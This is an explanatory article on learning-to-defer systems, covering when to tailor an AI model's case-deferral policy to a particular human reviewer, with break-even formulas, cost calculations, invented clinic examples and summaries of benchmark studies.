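# When it is worth tailoring an AI system's deferral to one human reviewer

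## What it means to tailor AI deferral to one reviewer

Some AI systems decide the cases they handle well and pass the rest to a human reviewer, which researchers call deferral. The deferral policy is the rule that determines who decides each case. Designers can tailor this policy to one reviewer's strengths and weaknesses, which can prevent errors while that person is on duty but cause errors when someone else takes over.

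In a hypothetical clinic, a model reads chest X-rays and passes some of them to the radiologist on duty. Half of the scans are checked for a lung nodule and half for a rib fracture, and the model is right on 85% of each kind. The day radiologist is right on 95% of the nodule scans but only 70% of the fracture scans, so a sensible policy sends her the nodule scans and leaves the fracture scans to the model. In the evening, a colleague takes over who is right on 70% of the nodule scans and 95% of the fracture scans. Unless someone changes the policy, he will still get the nodule scans, which the model reads more accurately than he does, and the model will still handle the fracture scans, which he reads more accurately.

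These figures are invented, but the situation is a common concern in the field. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) describes a radiology department where a doctor from a neighbouring hospital fills in during a staff shortage, a new radiologist joins, or a familiar one begins to decline because of illness.

### The optimal rule

Write $x$ for what the model sees of a case, $y$ for the true answer and $m$ for the reviewer's answer. The classifier $h$ is the part of the system that produces the model's own answer, $h(x)$. The deferral policy $r$ takes the value 1 when the case goes to the reviewer and 0 when the model keeps it. The error rate of the whole system is then

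$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x))\,\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]\;+\;r(x)\,\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is not, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over cases. Only one of the two terms is live on any given case. If the model decides, its mistakes count; if the reviewer decides, the reviewer's do.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved which policy makes this error rate as small as possible. The choice on one case does not affect any other, so it is enough to get each case right separately. The best classifier gives the most probable answer, so keeping the case carries an expected error of $1-\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$. Passing it on carries an expected error of $1-P(m=y\mid x)$. The smaller of the two wins:

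$$r^*(x)=1\quad\text{exactly when}\quad P(m=y\mid x)\;\ge\;\max_k P(y=k\mid x).$$

The system should defer when the reviewer is at least as likely as the model to be right on cases where the model's input is $x$. The reviewer may have information that $x$ lacks, such as a conversation with the patient, so a person can be more accurate than even the best possible classifier based on $x$.

Only the left side of the condition depends on who the reviewer is. Tailor and colleagues make this explicit by adding the reviewer, $e$, to that side, which becomes $P(m=y\mid x,e)$, and leaving the right side unchanged. When the evening radiologist takes over, the left side for the same nodule scan falls from 95% to 70% while the right side stays at 85%, so the system no longer defers.

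The simplest baseline is confidence-only deferral, in which the model hands over cases where its own confidence is low, whoever the reviewer is. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) traces this approach to work on classifiers with a reject option. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the usual objection. Suppose a model is poor at detecting non-pigmented melanoma and hands over every suspected case, but the doctor who receives them is even worse at detecting it. The model should then decide those cases itself, despite its uncertainty. Where the doctor knows an illness well, the model should hand over cases more often than it would based on its confidence alone.

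The rule assumes that a missed tumour and a false alarm are equally bad. Where one is worse than the other, the comparison has to use expected loss, and a reviewer's extra knowledge has value only if it would change the action. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, tested this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had read for five conditions, which gave 25 pairs of radiologist and condition. With both errors weighted equally, the radiologist's answer had some decision value in all 25 pairs, and that value tended to be larger on the cases where the answer most improved the model's prediction. When the researchers weighted a false alarm five times as heavily as a miss, they estimated that in 18 of the 25 pairs the radiologist's answer never changed the best action on any test image. A clinic that weighted errors this way would gain nothing by tailoring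 a policy to the radiologists in those 18 pairs, however much their knowledge differed.

### Learning the rule from a reviewer's record

The system has to estimate the two probabilities from data. The older method, learning with a reject option, gave the model a fixed penalty for every case it declined. Madras and colleagues replaced that penalty with the reviewer's loss on that case, and called the result learning to defer. They also showed that the two methods are equivalent if the reviewer's loss is the same on every case. The newer method takes advantage of the reviewer being good at some things and bad at others.

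Most later work builds on Mozannar and Sontag's version. Each training example consists of a case, its true answer and the reviewer's answer. A neural network scores the $K$ ordinary answers, plus deferral as an extra class. The training loss pushes up the true answer's score on every case, but pushes up deferral's score only on cases the reviewer got right. If $p$ is the reviewer's chance of being right on cases like $x$, then with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, answer $k$'s share of the total score settles at $P(y=k\mid x)/(1+p)$ and deferral's share settles at $p/(1+p)$. The denominators are equal, so picking the highest score reproduces the optimal rule.

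In this scheme, all the information about the reviewer comes from one column of the data, which records whether the reviewer was right. Replacing that column with another person's record makes the same procedure produce a different policy.

The claim that the reviewer matters in only one term needs a qualification, which Mozannar and Sontag illustrate. Their example has two groups of cases and a classifier that can draw only straight boundaries. The reviewer is perfect on the larger group. If the classifier is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups and will probably separate neither. If it is trained together with the deferral policy, it can leave the larger group to the reviewer and fit the smaller group well. This makes the system better, but the classifier now depends on the reviewer. For a model with limited capacity, tailoring can therefore change the classifier as well as the policy.

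### Four degrees of tailoring

Deferral policies differ in whose accuracy they put on the left-hand side of the rule.

Tailor and colleagues derive a shared policy by averaging the chance of a correct answer over the whole population of reviewers, separately for each kind of case. In the clinic, the two radiologists average 82.5% on nodules and the same on fractures. This is below the model's 85%, so the shared policy passes no scans to them, even though each radiologist beats the model on half of the scans. A change of shift doesn't make the policy perform worse, because it wasn't using either radiologist's strengths.

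A site-level policy uses the combined output of a clinic, team or workflow. One example is CoDoC, a research system that Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, describe. It sits on top of an existing diagnostic model, which stays unchanged, and it needs three things for each training case: the model's confidence score, the clinician's reading, and the truth as established by, say, a biopsy. A few hundred cases typically suffice. From these it learns the ranges of confidence in which the model does better than the clinicians and those in which it does worse. The inputs do not include the clinician's name. (The tests used historical data only, and no live clinic.)

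Site-level and shared policies can look alike, but a site's output reflects each reviewer in proportion to the number of cases they read. If the day radiologist reads four-fifths of the scans in each category, the clinic's combined accuracy is 90% on nodules and 75% on fractures. A site-level policy would then send nodules to whoever is on duty, as would a policy fitted to her alone. A small clinic may therefore unintentionally tailor a policy to one person.

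A tailored policy uses the record of one named reviewer. It makes the fullest use of that person's profile, but it needs enough of their answers to estimate it. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, call trained policies "tightly coupled" to the people whose answers they were trained on. In their skin-lesion experiments with simulated reviewers, the standard methods used 8,000 labelled images per reviewer for training and validation, which is more than most departments could collect from a stand-in.

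An adaptive policy takes two inputs, the case and a description of the current reviewer, and adjusts to that reviewer without full retraining. The description is often a context set, a small set of cases with known answers that the reviewer has judged. Tailor and colleagues suggest that a radiologist could produce one by diagnosing a few historical cases as a warm-up before a shift. One network condenses the set into a list of numbers, and the deferral score depends on both the scan and that list. Tailor and colleagues used context sets of 140 cases on the same skin-lesion images as Bary and colleagues, but their system first had to learn from ten other simulated reviewers. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead uses the reviewer's cumulative workload as the description. Adaptive policies can perform poorly for a reviewer unlike anyone in the training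 population, a weakness that *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* tries to fix.

### How a tailored policy breaks

The standard theory assumes that the reviewer at deployment is the reviewer in the training data. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, write that the assumption of a fixed pool of reviewers "rarely holds in practice", because clinicians work shifts and annotators join and leave. The assumption still appears in recent theory. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists changes in reviewers' behaviour and availability among the things it does not analyse. A mismatch occurs when a tailored policy is used with a person, or in a period, that it was not fitted to.

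The simplest case is when one reviewer replaces another. If an evening radiologist takes over with a policy fitted to the day radiologist, every comparison the policy makes still uses the day radiologist's accuracy. The damage depends on how much their accuracy profiles differ. If the profiles are the same, the policy works just as well for the evening radiologist.

If the reviewer is absent, the model has to decide the cases that the policy would have deferred. Its accuracy on them depends on how the classifier was trained. If the classifier was trained on all cases, the loss is limited, with accuracy on the clinic's nodule scans falling from 95% to 85%. If it was trained jointly with the policy, it may never have learned to handle those cases properly. Leitão and colleagues, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, point to this as a source of brittleness, because a jointly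 trained model cannot take over from analysts who become unavailable. Madras and colleagues had already mentioned that the classifier can be kept a good predictor on its own by stopping the training signal for deferral from altering it.

The same reviewer's accuracy can also change over time, for better or worse, which is called drift. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, show that the optimal rule keeps its form and only the reviewer's term becomes time-dependent: $P_t(m_t=y\mid x)$, the chance of being right at time $t$. Fatigue lowers accuracy over a shift, and a break may restore it. Leitão and colleagues note that reviewers also learn new concepts and update their beliefs. If a radiologist gets better at reading fractures after taking a course, her old policy becomes wrong because it still withholds fracture cases from her.

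Replacement and drift can both cause a policy to misallocate cases, either by deferring to a reviewer who is worse than the model on a case or by withholding a case from a reviewer who is better. Tailor and colleagues produced both errors in a small simulation with three reviewers, who were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time. The cases fell into three clusters, and in one of them the two possible answers were evenly mixed, so the model could only guess. A policy fitted to the average of the three reviewers deferred the same cases whichever reviewer was on duty. It sent too many cases to the 1% reviewer and too few of the mixed cases to the 95% reviewer. An adaptive policy deferred nothing to the 1% reviewer and the whole mixed cluster to the 95% reviewer. The experiment shows that a shared policy can misallocate cases for each reviewer even though it doesn't depend on any one of them.

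Deferring to a weak reviewer is an easier error to find than wrongly withholding a case. The weak reviewer's wrong answer goes on file, where a later check can expose it. A withheld case leaves no such record because, as Mou and colleagues point out, the system can observe a reviewer's correctness only on the cases it defers. After a month of evening shifts, the clinic could count the nodules that the evening radiologist misread, but it would have no record of how well he reads fractures because the policy never sent him any.

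## The break-even calculation for a tailored policy

A site considering a tailored policy has to weigh the errors the policy prevents with the right reviewer against the errors it adds with the wrong one. The first step is to estimate the maximum gain, which is the number of errors the policy would prevent if it always matched the reviewer on duty.

### The gain on one kind of case

Take a single kind of case, such as the clinic's nodule scans. Write $q$ for the model's accuracy on it, $a_i$ for reviewer $i$'s accuracy, and $w_i$ for the share of these cases that arrive while reviewer $i$ is on duty. If every reviewer has a tailored policy, the optimal rule gives the cases to whichever of the two is more accurate, and the system is right at a rate of $\max(a_i,q)$. A shared policy makes the choice once for everybody, using the average accuracy $\bar a=\sum_i w_i a_i$. The gain from tailoring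 is the difference:

$$G=\sum_i w_i\max(a_i,q)\;-\;\max(\bar a,\,q).$$

This difference is never negative. Each $\max(a_i,q)$ is at least $a_i$ and at least $q$, so the first term is at least $\bar a$ and at least $q$. It is therefore at least as large as the second term.

A little algebra gives a form that is easier to use. Let $U=\sum_i w_i\max(a_i-q,0)$ be the total lead of the reviewers who beat the model, and $D=\sum_i w_i\max(q-a_i,0)$ the total shortfall of those who do not, each weighted by time on duty. Then

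$$G=\min(U,D).$$

When the average reviewer beats the model, the shared policy defers every case, and tailoring recovers $D$ by keeping cases away from the weaker reviewers. When the model beats the average reviewer, the shared policy defers no cases, and tailoring recovers $U$ by sending cases to the stronger reviewers.

Differences between reviewers matter only when they change who should decide. If all the reviewers are more accurate than the model, or all are less accurate, either $U$ or $D$ is zero, and so is the gain. Suppose two radiologists share the work equally and the model scores 85%. If they score 99% and 86%, the system should defer to both, so tailoring gains nothing despite the 13-point gap between them. If they score 87% and 83%, they are only 4 points apart, but the system should defer only to the first, so tailoring raises its accuracy by one percentage point.

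Health economists use the same formula to decide whether to treat groups of patients differently. *The Value of Heterogeneity for Cost-Effectiveness Subgroup Analysis* (Espinoza, Manca and colleagues, 2014) averages the benefits of giving each subgroup its best treatment, then subtracts the benefit of the single treatment that is best on average. It also finds no gain where one treatment suits every subgroup, but the gain can be large otherwise. *Value of Information on Preference Heterogeneity and Individualized Care* (Basu and Meltzer, 2007) estimates that fitting treatment to individual 65-year-old prostate cancer patients in the United States was worth about $70 million a year, compared with $0.7 million for finding the treatment that was best on average.

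The formula gives a ceiling because it assumes that the site knows every reviewer's accuracy. *The Role of the Expected Value of Individualized Care in Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (2012), a glaucoma study, shows how far below the ceiling the gain from a real decision can be. Perfect individual treatment would have been worth €580 per patient, but what doctors knew about a patient when choosing treatment contributed almost nothing to that figure. A test that predicted how fast the disease would progress would have been worth at most €130. According to the study, the ceiling is most informative when it is close to zero. That seems right for reviewers too, because a site that finds $G\approx 0$ can stop the analysis there.

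### An example with two reviewers

In this invented example, a model is 80% accurate on two groups of cases, and 200 cases of each group arrive every month. Reviewer 1 is right on 95% of the first group and 70% of the second, and reviewer 2's accuracies are the reverse. They average 82.5% on each group, slightly better than the model, so the shared policy defers every case to whoever is on duty. That reviewer makes 10 errors on one group and 60 on the other, for a total of 70 a month.

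A policy tailored to reviewer 1 defers the first group to the reviewer on duty and leaves the second to the model. The model makes 40 errors a month on the second group. On the first group, reviewer 1 makes 10, for a total of 50, and reviewer 2 makes 60, for a total of 100. Compared with the shared policy, tailoring prevents 20 errors a month when reviewer 1 is on duty and adds 30 when reviewer 2 is.

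Write $s$ for the monthly saving, $c$ for the monthly cost and $m$ for the mismatch share. The average net saving is $(1-m)s-mc$, which reaches zero at

$$m^*=\frac{s}{s+c}=\frac{20}{20+30}=40\%.$$

Both policies send the first group to the person on duty, so they differ only on the second group. The tailored policy sends that group to the model, which makes 40 errors, while reviewer 1 would make 60 and reviewer 2 would make 10. When the mismatch share is 40%, the people on duty average 80% accuracy on the second group, the same as the model, so the two policies perform equally well. A site-level policy would change how it handles the second group at the same point.

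The break-even share also depends on the model. The table keeps the two reviewers as they are and changes only the model's accuracy.

| Model accuracy | Errors, shared | Errors, tailored and matched | Errors, tailored and mismatched | Saved when matched | Added when mismatched | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 70 | 60 | 110 | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 80% | 70 | 50 | 100 | 20 | 30 | 40% |
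| 82.5% | 70 | 45 | 95 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 85% | 60 | 40 | 90 | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| 90% | 40 | 30 | 80 | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 95% | 20 | 20 | 70 | 0 | 50 | 0% |

Tailoring helps most when the model is about as good as the average reviewer. As the model improves beyond that point, the benefit shrinks, reaching zero at 95%, where the model equals each reviewer on their better group. As the model improves toward 95%, the mismatched policy also becomes more harmful relative to the shared one, because it still sends reviewer 2 cases that the model now handles well. A site therefore needs to recalculate its break-even share after upgrading its model.

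### What happens when the accuracies are only estimates

The proof that the gain cannot be negative assumes the reviewers' true accuracies are known. A site has only estimates, so tailoring can do harm even when the reviewer it was designed for is on duty.

In *Understanding the Value of Individualized Information*, Olchanski, Cohen and colleagues (2017) simulated this for two clot-dissolving drugs given to patients with a possible heart attack. When the model predicting each patient's risk was well calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks matched the observed ones, choosing the drug individually was worth between $0 and $700 per person. When the model was badly calibrated, the value ranged from a loss of $600 to a gain of $600. Improving the badly calibrated model's ability to tell high-risk from low-risk patients made the results worse at first. A deferral policy tailored to the wrong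 reviewer has a similar fault, because it separates cases sharply but by another reviewer's strengths.

The risk is greatest where the true differences are small. *Shared Decision-Making under Bounded Rationality*, a theoretical study of doctors and patients, finds that personalised predictions can backfire when differences between patients are small relative to the doctor's errors.

Sampling noise also makes tailoring look better than it is. Suppose many reviewers are all exactly as accurate as the model, at 80%, so the true gain is zero. If the site tests each of them on 200 cases per group, some will score above 80% by luck and some below, and the formula will show a gain of about 1.1 points, or between four and five errors a month in the example. If the site divides the same 400 labels among 20 kinds of case, 20 labels each, the apparent gain grows to about 14 errors a month. *Individualized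 Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* describes the same problem in medicine, as a tipping point beyond which finer subgroups add too much uncertainty to help with decisions. The remedy is to fit the policy on one set of labels and estimate its gain on another.

### Set-up cost and payback time

Suppose that the site collects 400 answers from reviewer 1 at $5 each to fit the policy, and that each avoided error is worth $50. Set-up costs $2,000. With no mismatch the policy saves 20 errors, or $1,000, a month and pays for itself in 2 months. With a 10% mismatch share the net saving falls to 15 errors, or $750, and payback takes 2.7 months. In general, for a set-up cost $K$ and a value $v$ per avoided error,

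$$\text{payback time}=\frac{K}{v\,[\,s-m(s+c)\,]}.$$

As the mismatch share grows, payback time rises slowly at first and then steeply. It is 4 months at a 20% share and 8 months at 30%, and at 40% the policy never breaks even.

The number of reviewers also matters. Giving each of the two reviewers their own policy, with the software switching policies at login, removes the mismatch but doubles the set-up cost. The saving stays at 20 errors a month because only one reviewer works at a time. For ten reviewers with similarly uneven profiles sharing the same 400 cases, set-up would cost $20,000 and take 20 months to pay back. Tailoring therefore suits sites where each reviewer handles many cases.

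A tailored policy costs more than the five dollars paid for each label. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) says that analyses of learning to defer generally take the labels as given or assume that researchers can acquire them without a budget. Its own method counts each query to an expert against a budget during training. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, also include the staff time for cleaning data and for deploying and maintaining a model, and the extra risk of any new deployment. Someone also has to check that each reviewer gets the right policy, and Espinoza and colleagues count the equivalent monitoring among the costs of treating subgroups differently.

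### Turning tenure and delay into a mismatch share

Few sites record a mismatch share, but most know how long reviewers stay and how long an update takes. Suppose each reviewer stays for $T$ months, each newcomer differs from the previous reviewer as much as the two reviewers in the example differ from each other, and the old policy keeps running for $d$ months after a handover. The mismatch share is then $d/T$. A one-month delay with a ten-month tenure gives 10%. With the same delay, tenures must be longer than 2.5 months to keep the share under the 40% limit.

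Each newcomer also brings a new set-up cost. Over one tenure, the policy saves $sT-(s+c)d$ errors, and for this to cover $K$ the tenure must satisfy

$$T>\frac{K}{vs}+\frac{d}{m^*}.$$

In the example, the first term is 2 months and a one-month delay adds 2.5 months, so tailoring is worthwhile only if reviewers stay longer than 4.5 months. A two-month delay raises this threshold to 7 months.

The site can lower this threshold by going back to the shared policy as soon as reviewer 1 leaves. It then misses the savings from tailoring during the delay but adds no errors, so the required tenure with a one-month delay drops from 4.5 months to 3. Refitting for reviewer 2 then takes the usual 2 months to pay for itself, because the $2,000 refit prevents only 20 more errors a month than the shared policy. Compared with leaving the old policy in place, the refit prevents 50 errors a month and seems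 to pay for itself in less than a month, but switching to the shared policy prevents 30 of those errors for free.

Short absences also reduce the saving. If reviewer 2 covers one day in five and nobody changes the policy, the mismatch share is 20% and half the saving is lost.

Gradual drift needs a slightly different calculation, because the policy gets worse a little at a time. Regol and colleagues express the cost of retraining as $\alpha=c_r/(eN)$, where $c_r$ is the cost of one retraining, $e$ the cost of an error and $N$ the number of cases in a period. In the example $\alpha=2000/(50\times 400)=0.1$, so one retraining costs as much as 10 extra percentage points of error for a month. They prove an upper limit on the number of retrainings worth doing over $H$ periods, $H-\sqrt{\alpha/\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the most that one period's newer training data can change the error rate. If $\ell$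 is half a percentage point a month, the limit is seven retrainings in a year and none for a site planning five months ahead. They also found that the common practice of retraining whenever a statistical test detects a shift leads to far too many retrainings when each one is expensive.

### Errors of different severity

If every error becomes ten times as costly, $s$ and $c$ grow in proportion and the break-even share stays at 40%, but at $500 an error the payback time falls from 2 months to about 6 days. High stakes alone are therefore no argument against tailoring, and they make the set-up cost easier to justify.

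The break-even share moves when the errors added under mismatch are worse than the ones saved. Suppose that reviewer 2 works nights, when the patients are sicker and an error does ten times as much harm. If $\rho$ is the ratio of the two harms,

$$m^*=\frac{s}{s+\rho c}=\frac{20}{20+10\times 30}\approx 6\%.$$

When all errors were equal, a 10% mismatch share only lengthened the break-even time from 2 months to 2.7, but now it makes tailoring do more harm than good. A site should therefore look at what kinds of cases arrive when a stand-in is likely to be on duty. Nights, holidays and staff shortages may well bring a different mix from an ordinary weekday.

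When misses and false alarms differ in harm, the gain formula, like the optimal rule, needs to use expected loss instead of accuracy. *Evaluation of Prediction Models for Decision-Making*, a commentary on medical risk models, recommends this kind of weighting over statistical measures of model quality because it can show whether a model does more good than harm.

### Failures that no saving can offset

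In an expected-value sum, 20 small savings can offset one large harm. That is reasonable when errors are frequent and reversible and fall on roughly the same people who benefit, but much less so when a single failure could kill someone or close the service, or when night patients bear the harm while day patients get the savings.

The calculation is also hard to apply when $\rho$ is large. The break-even share is about 0.7% at $\rho=100$ and below 0.1% at $\rho=1000$, so a site needs to know its mismatch share to a fraction of a percent, and one unplanned sick day could push the site over the limit. The failure rate is just as hard to estimate. If a site sees no such failure in $n$ cases, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about $3/n$. To show that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 cases, it needs about 30,000 cases without one, which would take more than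 six years at 400 cases a month.

The alternative is to set a limit on the error rate first, then look for savings only among policies that meet it. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) applies this approach to a system in which one AI model drafts answers and a second checks them. Human experts judge a sample of the answers before deployment. The method approves a rule for releasing answers without review only if those judgments show, at a chosen confidence level, that the error rate among released answers is below the limit. If no rule passes, every task goes to a human.

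Whether an error limit rules out tailoring can depend on the period it applies to. Suppose the two-reviewer site will not accept an error rate above 20%. The shared policy always meets this limit, at 17.5%. The tailored policy has an error rate of 12.5% when matched and 25% when mismatched. With a 10% mismatch share, its average is 13.75%, lower than the shared policy's, but it exceeds the limit whenever reviewer 2 is on duty. It would therefore meet a limit on the yearly average, but a limit on each reviewer's shifts would rule it out unless the site could switch it off at every handover.

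When the error limit is strict, there may be too little evidence to approve a good policy. On a set of difficult questions about financial reports, Cho and Sun had a release rule with an error rate of only 1.48%. With a limit of 5% and 800 expert judgements, their method did not approve the rule in any of 30 trials. With a limit of 10%, it approved the rule in 22.

### The cost of showing that one policy is better

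Cho and Sun also used simulations to measure how the number of expert judgements needed grows as the margin shrinks. The limit on errors was 10%, and the goal was to find an acceptable rule that released at least 90% of tasks. When the best rule's error rate was 5 points below the limit, 600 judgements were enough to reach the goal in nine runs out of ten, but when it was 1 point below, 16,300 were needed. In a second simulation, every rule had the same low error rate and differed only in how many tasks it released. The number of judgements needed rose from 300 when the rival rules were 5 points apart to 5,100 when they were 1 point apart. Both results roughly follow an inverse-square law, where halving the difference quadruples the number of judgements needed. For the margin below the error limit, Cho and Sun proved that no method can avoid this growth.

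Their simulations do not compare tailored with shared policies, but the same law applies to that comparison. In the two-reviewer example, the policies differ only on the second group, where the model scores 80% and reviewer 1 scores 70%. If their errors are independent, the site would need about 290 cases answered by both to confirm the difference, by a standard calculation (5% significance, 80% power). At $5 each, these cases add $1,450 to the set-up cost and extend the payback time from 2 months to about 3.5. If reviewer 1 scored 78% instead, the site would need about 6,500 cases, at a cost of $32,500, to confirm a saving of four errors a month.

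The site's current policy determines how much of this evidence it can get without paying for extra reviews. According to Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, a site that has the model's answers even on cases that went to a human can compare the model with the human on every deferred case. If each case has only one answer, the site can estimate the effect of deferral only at the cutoff, by comparing cases that just qualified for deferral with similar ones that just missed it. The two-reviewer site's shared policy defers every case, so if the site also stores the model's answers and can establish the truth, it can test the tailored policy on its own records before switching. After the switch, the model decides every case in the second group, so the site would have to pay a reviewer to read some of them as well.

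Gathering more evidence sometimes costs more than the evidence is worth. *Addressing Subgroup Specific Treatment Effects to Avoid Inefficient Care*, a simulation study in health economics, found that when subgroups are known to differ, relying on statistical tests to decide whether to treat them differently leads to worse decisions than using all the available evidence. Espinoza and colleagues calculate the most that further evidence could be worth by subtracting the expected result of deciding now from the expected result of deciding once the truth is known. Suppose the site thinks there is a 70% chance that tailoring will save 20 errors a month and a 30% chance that it will add 10. Adopting it now saves 11 errors a month on average. If the site could learn the truth first, it would adopt the policy only if it saved errors, for an average saving of 14 a month. The information is therefore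 worth at most 3 errors a month, or $1,800 over a year, which is just enough to pay for the 290 double readings.

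## Benchmarks in which the trained-for reviewer is replaced

For the break-even calculation, a site needs to know how a deferral policy performs with a reviewer who was not in the policy's training data. Tailor and colleagues were the first to test this directly, comparing a shared policy with an adaptive one on simulated reviewers.

Their smallest experiment simulates three reviewers who are right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time. In its mixed cluster, where the two possible answers are equally common, the model is right half the time. The reviewers average 58.7%, so the best shared policy defers the whole cluster to whoever is on duty. When that is the worst reviewer, accuracy on the cluster falls to 1%. If the three work equal hours, adapting to each reviewer would raise accuracy on the cluster by 16 percentage points according to the gain formula, entirely by keeping cases away from the 1%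 reviewer.

The researchers' shared policy also deferred too few of the mixed cases to the 95% reviewer. Averaging cannot explain that error, because the average reviewer still outperforms the model on those cases. Imperfect training is the likelier cause. The 1% reviewer is also unusual. On a question with two possible answers, a reviewer who is wrong 99% of the time is very informative, because the system could reverse every answer. The simulation illustrates over-deferral well, but it is a poor guide to how large the problem usually is.

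### Ten simulated reviewers, five of them replaced

The main experiments use three sets of images: CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks; German traffic signs in 43 classes; and HAM10000, skin-lesion images in seven classes. Each simulated reviewer is always right on five classes of traffic signs, or on one class in each of the other two sets. On every other class, the reviewer gives the correct answer with probability $p$, which Tailor and colleagues call the overlap probability, and otherwise guesses at random. The system trained with ten such reviewers. For the test, the researchers replaced five of them with new ones and drew one of the ten at random for each image.

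They repeated this with overlaps from 0.1, where the reviewers specialize in different things, to 0.95, where they are nearly identical. At low overlap, the adaptive policy clearly beat the shared one in both overall accuracy and how often reviewers were right on the cases they received. Its lead narrowed as the overlap rose.

Raising the overlap also makes the reviewers more accurate. With ten classes and an overlap of $p$, a reviewer's accuracy outside their specialty is $p+(1-p)/10$, so the average CIFAR-10 reviewer is right on 27% of images at an overlap of 0.1 and on 96% at 0.95. To see how this affects the two policies, suppose the model correctly gives a photo a 60% chance of showing a cat and a 40% chance of showing a dog. Suppose also that there are ten reviewers, one specialist per class, who work equally often. The table gives each reviewer's chance of being right.

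| Overlap | Cat specialist | Dog specialist | Each other reviewer | Average reviewer | Gain from adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67.6% | 51.4% | 19% | 27.1% | 0.8 points |
| 0.4 | 78.4% | 67.6% | 46% | 51.4% | 2.6 points |
| 0.8 | 92.8% | 89.2% | 82% | 83.8% | 0 |
| 0.95 | 98.2% | 97.3% | 95.5% | 96.0% | 0 |

At an overlap of 0.1, only the cat specialist beats the model's 60%. A shared policy keeps the photo, while an adaptive policy defers it when the cat specialist is on duty. At 0.8 and above, every reviewer beats the model, so both policies defer the photo and adapting to the reviewer has no benefit.

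On this photo the gain is larger at 0.4 than at 0.1, yet Tailor and colleagues found the widest gap where reviewers were most specialised. One photo is not conclusive, but some of that gap may come from a badly trained shared policy. Figures in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) support this explanation. The paper repeats the CIFAR-10 comparison with a deliberately small model that is right 76.3% of the time and reviewers who are always right on some classes and always wrong on the rest. The table shows accuracy relative to the model working alone.

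| Classes each reviewer knows | Shared policy | Adaptive policy | Adaptive lead over shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | −11.8 points | −0.9 points | 10.9 points |
| 5 of 10 | −3.8 points | +4.4 points | 8.2 points |
| 8 of 10 | +9.3 points | +12.9 points | 3.6 points |

The adaptive policy has its largest lead over the shared policy in the row where both do worse than the model alone. A correctly fitted shared policy should never do worse than the model, because it can leave every case to the model. The shared policy's 11.8-point deficit is therefore a training failure. A site that measured only the lead over the shared policy would credit adaptation with a 10.9-point gain, even though turning deferral off would work better. The fair comparison is with the model alone or a working shared policy, whichever performs better.

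Two features of the experiments by Tailor and colleagues also limit what a site can conclude from them. Their accuracy curves pool the five familiar reviewers with the five new ones, so they do not show performance with new reviewers alone. When the researchers capped the proportion of images the system could defer, the main version of the adaptive policy stayed competitive with the shared policy on traffic signs and skin lesions only at the lowest overlap they tested.

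The simulations did not test a policy tailored to one reviewer and then used with another, but their accuracies allow a rough estimate of how much accuracy that mismatch would lose. Suppose the model is 90% accurate on every CIFAR-10 class and a policy tailored to the cat specialist sends all the cat photos to whoever is on duty. With the cat specialist, accuracy on those photos, a tenth of the images, rises from 90% to 100%, a gain of 1 point overall. If a reviewer with another specialty takes over at an overlap of 0.1, accuracy on the cat photos falls to 19%, a loss of 7.1 points overall. Tailoring then breaks even if the reviewer is mismatched $1/(1+7.1)$, or about 12%, of the time. At an overlap of 0.8, the replacement is right on 82% of the cat photos, so the loss is only 0.8 points and the break-even share rises to 56%. At 0.95, every reviewer beats the model on every class, so all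 the policies defer everything and replacing a reviewer does almost no harm.

### How an adaptive policy reads a context set

Tailor and colleagues used context sets of 50 images for CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, and 140 for the skin lesions. Each entry $d_b=(x_b,y_b,m_b)$ holds an image, its true answer and the reviewer's answer.

The image network that serves the classifier first turns each image into a list of numbers, and a further layer does the same for the two answers. A small network $\gamma$ then combines these into 128 numbers that summarise how the reviewer did on that image. The description of the reviewer is the average over the $B$ entries:

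$$\psi=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\gamma(d_b).$$

Because $\psi$ is an average, the order of the entries does not affect it. For each new case, another network computes a deferral score from the case's image features and $\psi$. The system then compares this score with the scores of the ordinary answers, which do not depend on $\psi$.

During training, the researchers repeatedly drew new context sets from the ten training reviewers so that the networks learned to interpret context sets in general. This phase needs far more answers than the context sets do. All ten reviewers answered all 10,000 traffic-sign training images, giving 100,000 answers. Simulated answers are free, but at the $5 per answer assumed for the two-reviewer site, 100,000 answers would cost $500,000.

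Plain averaging gives every entry in a reviewer's record equal weight, which can hide a strength on one kind of case. A doctor who is poor overall may be excellent on images like the new one. Tailor and colleagues therefore added an attention mechanism, which gives more weight to entries that resemble the new case. If the new image shows a car, the reviewer's record on cars counts for more.

One test of attention used CIFAR-100, with its 100 classes merged into 20 broader ones. Each simulated reviewer was always right on 12 of the original classes, but the context set of 100 images recorded only the broad classes. To find a reviewer's strengths, the system had to identify which images within a broad class the reviewer got right. The version with attention beat plain averaging, and beat fine-tuning by a larger margin. This result matters for real reviewers if their strengths follow distinctions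 that the answer labels do not record, such as the type of scanner or the age of the patient.

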